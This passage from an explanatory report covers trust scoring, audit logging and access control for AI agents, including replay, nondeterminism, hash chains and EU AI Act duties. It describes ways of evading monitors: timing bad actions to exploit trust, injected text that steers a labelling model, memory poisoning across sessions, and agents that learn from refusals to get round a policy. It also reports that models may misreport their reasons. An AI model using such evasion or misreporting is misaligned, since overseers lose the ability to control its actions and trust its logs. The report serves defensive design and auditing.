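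Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with versions of the same models that didn't. When the scripted player was always right, the models with memory checked much less:

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
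| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% |

Trust saved coins here because the partner was reliable. When the partner was reliable for three games but failed in games four and five, checking rose again, from 1.33 to 2.51 per game for Opus and from 2.20 to 2.87 for Sonnet.

The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at the partner if it failed in the first two games, but 24% if it failed in games one and five, about what a player would get if checks were spread evenly. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. An attacker could presumably exploit this by spacing out bad actions, much as a gradual decline gets past TRAP. Chen didn't test that, since the scripted partner followed a fixed schedule and never tried to profit from the others' trust.

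Constant checking isn't a good answer either, at least in this game. Across the scenarios with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most often, and its survival rate was 43.8%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1. Almost all of Flash's deaths occurred because nobody had volunteered. The game punishes delay harshly, so it exaggerates the harm caution does. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

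### Moving a score between companies

A company that encounters an unfamiliar agent would like to use the record the agent has built up elsewhere. Hood proposes a format for this in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The draft has no official standing.

An issuer calculates a trust score between 0 and 1 and signs it, along with the time of calculation, as part of the agent's identity document. Hood leaves the formula to each issuer and compares issuers to credit bureaus, which lenders rely on without knowing exactly how scores are calculated. The receiving company must check the signature and accept scores only from issuers it recognises. It should also reject scores older than the recommended maximum age: 24 hours for read-only requests, five minutes for actions with external effects and 30 seconds for purchases.

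Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that one company should never pass another a score without the evidence behind it. In their example, a personal assistant arranging to rent a flat hands part of the work to the letting agency's agent. If the assistant passes on only its estimate that a request matches the user's wishes, the agency's agent can't see the conversation behind that estimate. The agency can accept the number blindly, try to repeat the judgement without the information it needs, or ask for the evidence, which might mean sending one company's private records to another. Bhatia and Neuman think a bare score is worse than none if the recipient trusts it, because without a score the recipient at least knows that it has to judge for itself.

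Bhatia and Neuman object to passing on an estimate about one action, while Hood's score describes an agent's general behaviour. Bhatia and Neuman even want a lasting reputation penalty for agents whose mistakes have to be undone. But much of their objection also applies to Hood's score. Two issuers can legitimately give the same agent different scores, and a reader can't tell from either score whether the agent earned it by taking notes or by making payments.

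Hood's safeguards solve part of the problem. A signature prevents forgery, and accepting only recognised issuers keeps out the anonymous reviewers that flood ERC-8004. The time limits prevent an agent from presenting last month's score, but an issuer can use year-old evidence to recalculate a score 30 seconds before a purchase. Hood also recommends that issuers publish their methods and divide the score into dimensions such as identity, behaviour and compliance. A behaviour score of 0.70 is more informative than a total of 0.78, but the recipient can't check either.

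The comparison with credit bureaus is weaker than it looks because agents have no similar shared measure yet. Lenders broadly agree on what a missed payment is, and they can compare old scores with who later repaid. Xiong and colleagues found that ERC-8004 ratings aren't comparable with one another, partly because reviewers choose what a number measures, such as uptime or success rate.

Bhatia and Neuman would allow a score to be transferred only with a cryptographic summary of its evidence. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether a summary can preserve the meaning without leaking private data. Until this is known, a company could use a recognised issuer's low score as a reason to restrict an agent, but require its own evidence before granting more authority.

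### Limiting what a score can unlock

Decay and risk weighting make trust harder to keep or earn, but neither stops a patient attacker. An attacker can avoid losing points for idleness by working every day. Giving less weight to old evidence also leaves less evidence to judge by. Microsoft's moving average is roughly as informative as a plain average of the last 19 signals, and 19 clean operations are compatible with a violation rate of about 15%.

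Risk weighting, as in SAFEFLOW, makes sensitive work count for more, so an attacker can no longer earn the right to make payments just by taking notes. The attacker has to do sensitive work well for a while, which takes time and effort, but can still choose when to stop behaving well.

A cap limits the damage even if nobody predicts the defection. *AgentValve* points out that a buyer who bases a payment decision directly on a reputation score may put an unlimited amount at risk, because nothing in the score limits it. In the earlier example, suppose the agent still processes $10,000 a month but may never hold more than $4,000 at once. Stealing the $4,000 would then bring in less than the $5,000 its future fees are worth, so even the impatient owner would do better to stay honest.

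Caps can also depend on fixed attributes. Hood's draft limits an agent whose identity nobody has verified to simple read queries, however high its trust score, unless it has an additional certificate.

The drawback is that even an honest agent with a long record must ask before exceeding the cap. The cap also has to cover all of an owner's agents together, because ten agents with a limit of $4,000 each could put $40,000 at risk.

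## What must an auditor be able to check, and which designs allow it?

Suppose that in November the assistant copied some of the manager's mail into a calendar event and invited the stranger as a guest. In March, an auditor asks why the system allowed this, whether it would do so again and who was responsible. The answers depend on how the system set the label that let the call through:

| How the system sets the label | Predict a decision | Reconstruct it | Explain it by a rule | Attribute it to a person |
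|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the run | Yes, for a given sequence of calls | Yes | Yes | Whoever approved the label |
| Propagated | Yes, for given inputs in a given order | Yes, with a log of what the agent read | Yes, down to the item that tightened the label | Whoever set the starting labels and the rule |
| Judged by a model | Only the range of possible decisions | Yes, if the log includes the model's answer | Only from the label onwards | Whoever chose the model and wrote its prompt |
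| Computed from behaviour | Only for a given future record | Yes, with the history | Yes, but the rule may be a formula over hundreds of events | Whoever chose the formula and the threshold |

Fixed labels do well in every column, which is the basis of Ji and colleagues' argument for SEAgent. Propagated labels do almost as well, but they are harder to predict over a whole deployment. If the inbox always has the label "unfiltered", an auditor can tell on the first day that SEAgent's policy will block every calendar entry after the assistant has read mail. If labels propagate from each sender, whether the policy blocks an entry depends on who sent the mail the assistant read.

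When a model chooses the label, an auditor can trace the explanation back to the label but no further, because no rule shows why the model chose it. The label is also harder to attribute to a person. Whoever approved a fixed label made a decision about that particular tool, but the person who wrote the labelling prompt never saw the newsletter.

### What a company must store to replay a decision

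An auditor replays a decision by running the stored inputs through the system again and comparing the result with the log. This is a stronger check than reading the log because it can expose a false entry or a monitor that failed to apply its rules.

| Label | What the company must store |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The proposed call, the label table and the policy version |
| Propagated | The same, plus a flow log of what the agent read, in order, with starting labels |
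| Judged by a model | The same, plus the model version, the complete prompt, the sampling settings and the model's answer |
| Computed from behaviour | The call, the policy version, the score's formula and parameters, and the agent's full behaviour history |

The auditor needs the versions of the label table and policy that were in force in November. Even with fixed labels, these may not be enough. SEAgent's decisions also depend on the route that information took, and it deletes its graph of that route at the end of each round, so a company would have to save a copy before then.

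A labelling prompt usually contains the message being labelled, so storing the prompt means keeping private mail for as long as anyone might ask about the decision. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests putting hashes in the main log and the full text in a separate store with restricted access. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a text is the original, but not to recover a text that the company has deleted.

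How much history an auditor needs to check a score depends on the formula. SAFEFLOW's score uses the last 100 operations, so the auditor needs only those. Microsoft's moving average builds each score on the previous one, so the auditor has to start from the agent's first day or trust an earlier score. If an agent's level depends on the path it took, as in TRAP, the log must include the level as well as the score.

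An auditor can reproduce a score from the inputs in the log, but that doesn't show whether those inputs were judged correctly. Suppose SAFEFLOW's log shows 99 clean operations and one violation, which is just enough for promotion if all have the same weight. If the verifier missed a violation among the 99, the agent should not have been promoted, but an auditor who replays the formula will get the same score and find nothing wrong.

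### Why a model can give different answers to the same input

A language model generates text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

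In practice, a model's outputs still vary at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a common assumption that these settings are enough to prevent it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why. Computers round the numbers inside a model, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

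A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. How busy the server is can therefore slightly change the model's token probabilities. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000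 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

A label is only a word or two, so it gives a model fewer chances to diverge than an essay does. But a model may reason at length before it answers, and Ma and colleagues found that labels can vary a great deal. They ran 50 authorisation queries 20 times each with identical inputs:

| Output | Share of queries with the same result in all 20 runs |
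|---|---|
| MetaPermit's five labels | 6% |
| Verdict from a model that decides directly | 32% |
| MetaPermit's verdict, from labels and fixed rules | 42% |

The fixed rules removed some of the variation, because different combinations of labels can lead to the same verdict. Even so, 29 of the 50 queries got a different verdict at least once. On average, 90% of a query's runs agreed with its most common verdict, so an auditor who reran one decision would usually get the original answer but sometimes the opposite. Ma and colleagues left the temperature and seed at the provider's defaults, so the variation comes from both deliberate randomness and rounding. A company that controlled the temperature and seed would probably see less variation.

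Exact replay is possible, though it takes work. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed fixes only the random choices, and removing the numerical differences requires changing the software that runs the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes changes already available for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, whose overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exact results. A company could use LLM-42 only for the requests that set labels, and those requests are short.

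The auditor would also need the same hardware and software versions, because Thinking Machines Lab's fix doesn't guarantee identical results across different ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often can't control the hardware. If a supplier withdraws the model and nobody has kept a copy, replay is impossible.

Even if an auditor could exactly replay how the model labeled past emails, they couldn't predict its next label. A new email that differs from an old one by a single word might get a different label, and the auditor could only find out by running the model on it.

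### Does logging every label change give full auditability?

Li and colleagues write that SAFEFLOW logs all label adjustments with reasoning and evidence, "ensuring full auditability and accountability". For each piece of information, the log includes its source, original level, intended recipient, and any verifier that changed the level. Each entry also has a time, an identification number and the user's original task.

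The fields that Li and colleagues list are nearly enough to reconstruct a verifier's decision. Suppose the verifier raised the trust level of the pop-up that offered a cheap tablet for a social security number. An auditor could find the entry, see the level before and after, and read the verifier's reasons. To replay the judgement, the auditor would also need the verifier's model version, prompt and sampling settings, which aren't among those fields.

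Even with a perfect log of 1,000 of the verifier's judgements, an auditor can't be sure how it will judge a reworded pop-up, because the verifier is a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3.

The log contains the reasons the verifier wrote down, but Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. An auditor can check some of those reasons against other entries, for example whether the pop-up came from the page the agent had opened, but a reason can be accurate without having caused the decision. To make a person accountable, the company would also have to record who approved the verifier's model and prompt, because the log entry identifies only the verifier.

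### What recent audit designs record

Ordinary agent logs contain much less than SAFEFLOW's. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier study that ran existing logs through a rule-checking program. Because the logs rarely included approvals and never included times, the program flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

One design, state-transfer auditing, covers eight points at which the software around the model moves information. These include reading a tool's result, summarising a long conversation, saving something to memory, taking an action and undoing one. Each record contains the labels of what went in and what came out, lists the checks the software ran, and marks each check as deterministic or model-based, so an auditor knows which results to recompute.

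Software can easily lose labels when it rewrites text. Suppose the assistant reads the newsletter, summarises the conversation to save space and later stores a sentence from the summary in memory. If the summary loses the label "untrusted", next week's run may treat the stranger's sentence as the user's own. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on its use.

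They tested their design on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. For the faulty runs, they counted how often the records led to the exact step where the fault began:

| Records | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| A standard log of the agent's steps | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| All eight transfers, deterministic checks only | 91.7% |
| All eight transfers, all checks | 98.3% |
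| All eight transfers, without sources and labels | 48.3% |

Removing the sources and labels hurt performance more than removing any other part Shah and Kathrotia tested. The deterministic checks typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond per record, so speed is hardly a reason to leave them out. But the planted faults were of kinds the records were designed to catch, so the 98.3% result is probably close to the best case. Shah and Kathrotia also acknowledge that finding the faulty step doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

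*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. Its Agent-BOM also records what happened during the run. One layer of its graph contains the agent's models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and links connect it to another layer containing the agent's inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. After the postmark-mcp theft, for example, a company could have started at the tool and followed the links to every email that passed through it, if the graph included the tool's version.

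Agent-BOM was built into OpenClaw, an agent program, and used to reconstruct four complex attacks. One of them stored malicious text in memory in one session and used it in another. Four known attacks can't show how often the graph would mislead an auditor who didn't already know what had happened. The reasoning in the graph is only what the agent recorded, so it has the same weakness as the verifier's written reasons.

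Records should include refused calls too. In Nian and colleagues' example, a log left out a blocked email that may have been an attempt to get around the policy. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents a monitor called ARM that adds every refusal to its graph and links it to the agent's next call, since an agent may learn something from a refusal and pass it on. ARM computes its decisions from the graph by fixed rules, so an auditor can recompute them. In Chinaei's test, ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simpler monitor that tracked only returned data missed them all. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM may also flag harmless calls that follow a refusal.

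ARM protects its log with a hash chain, as does Shah and Kathrotia's design. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so editing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can hide an edit by recalculating every hash. Shah and Kathrotia leave out the case where the operator does this, which may be the most important case for an outside auditor because the operator is usually the company under audit. If the company regularly sent the latest hash to someone else, changes to earlier entries would be detectable.

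*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on agent records, few of which report any protection against tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain of records, so there is no common test for comparing these designs.

### What official texts require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but an ordinary email assistant usually isn't one.

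These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also puts the Act's full effect in 2028. Michael Cooper argues that the logging duty moved to the new dates with its content unchanged (Data Governance Signal, *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*).

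Article 12 allows inferred labels and doesn't mention prompts, sampling settings or model versions. A company could therefore probably comply with a log that records each label but not the information needed to recompute it. Six months is also a short retention period for an audit. If the auditor asked about the November event in June, the company might already have deleted the records.

NIST's catalogue of safeguards calls for audit records that establish what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. It doesn't require fixed labels, and some of its optional controls let attributes and rights change while a system is running.

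Even mandatory access control, as NIST defines it, allows the central policy to change labels, though it forbids the agent to do so. Label propagation easily fits this definition. Using a model to assign labels fits it less well, because an outsider who can mislead the model in effect gains some control over the labels.

### Keeping inference within fixed limits

These texts leave the choice open, so a company can combine inference with limits that an auditor can check. For example, a model can draft the labels, and a person can correct and freeze them before the run, as Ji and colleagues did. An auditor can then treat them like any other fixed labels.

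The company should also keep the model's draft, so an auditor can see how much the reviewer changed. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, people and o1 disagreed on about 5% of the labels. If a reviewer approved 400 draft labels without changing any, an auditor would have good reason to ask whether the reviewer had read them.

Another way is to let a model tighten a policy during the run but require a person's approval to loosen it. Progent does this. Its model writes a policy for each task and can revise it, and a logic program called an SMT solver checks whether the revision would expand the agent's permissions. In the refund example, a lower limit on the payment to Bob could take effect at once, but adding Eve's account would need the user's approval.

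An auditor can repeat the solver's check and confirm that every expansion had an approval. Ma and colleagues cite results in which Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, so the restriction is compatible with a policy that adapts to each task. The starting policy is still a weak point because a model writes it and may permit too much. An administrator could prevent this by setting a fixed outer policy that no task's policy may exceed.

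A fixed ceiling on what a trust score can unlock lets an auditor check the limits of an agent's access without knowing its score. Suppose an administrator lets the inbox assistant earn permission to create calendar entries, but never to send email. The auditor knows that no score will let the assistant send email, and knows who set that limit. To tell whether it will have calendar access next Tuesday, the auditor would need its record up to then.

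Fixed rules can also limit the effect of a model's labels. Of the 96 combinations of labels in MetaPermit, only 8 allow a call. In all 8, the model has found that:

- the user wants an action and the request is comprehensible;
- the tool is relevant to it;
- the arguments match it.

The auditor therefore knows which errors an attacker would have to cause. Ma and colleagues tried to cause these errors by giving the labelling model 95 malicious calls, along with text that revealed the rules and told the model which values to choose. The text often changed the risk label, but MetaPermit blocked all 95 calls because the model still classified the arguments as a mismatch.

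They also compared MetaPermit with a version in which the same model gave the verdict directly:

| Model | Tasks completed, direct verdict | Tasks completed, MetaPermit | Attack success, direct verdict | Attack success, MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.96% | 45.66% | 0.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.75% | 29.25% | 0.25% | 0.00% |

The more auditable version did better on both measures, so fixed rules don't have to make an agent less useful. But part of the improvement may come from a warning in the labelling prompt that tool results might contain injections. The prompt for direct verdicts didn't include that warning.

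### AgentGuard's three kinds of check

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines written rules, a model's judgement and manual review. A small program beside the agent sends every proposed tool call to a central server, together with the agent's identity, role and trust level. The server can consider these details along with the tool's attributes, the call's arguments and earlier events in the session. It then allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person.

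A company could set it up for the inbox assistant like this:

| Check | What it does | What an auditor can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Denies email to addresses outside the company | Replay the decision from the call and the policy version |
| Model | Judges whether a calendar entry matches the user's request | Read the stored answer, and repeat it only if the model runs deterministically |
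| Person | Reviews events with outside guests | See who approved the event and ask that person why |

A person's decision is no easier to replay than a model's, since the same reviewer might decide differently on another day. But a named reviewer made the decision and can answer questions about it.

For each relevant call, AgentGuard displays the rules that matched, the final decision and data for an audit. This gives an auditor much of what they need to explain the decision. Companies can change the policies through the same screen and adapt the prompts for the model's check, so the log also has to identify which policy and prompt versions were in force when the call was made.

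How much an auditor can predict depends on the order of the three checks and what happens when they disagree, but Luo and colleagues specify neither. Suppose the stranger's event has an outside guest and the model wrongly finds that it matches the user's request. If each check can only block a call, the event still goes to a person for review, and the rules limit what the system can allow. But if the model's approval lets the event skip that review, the rules no longer set that limit.

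The trust level raises a similar problem because it comes from the agent's side. An attacker who controlled the agent might report a higher level than an administrator had assigned, and the server's log would then show a correct decision based on a false label. The company could avoid this by storing trust levels on the server and looking them up by the agent's verified identity. Luo and colleagues report no measurements, so it's unclear how often the model's check is wrong or how many calls the reviewers would have to read.
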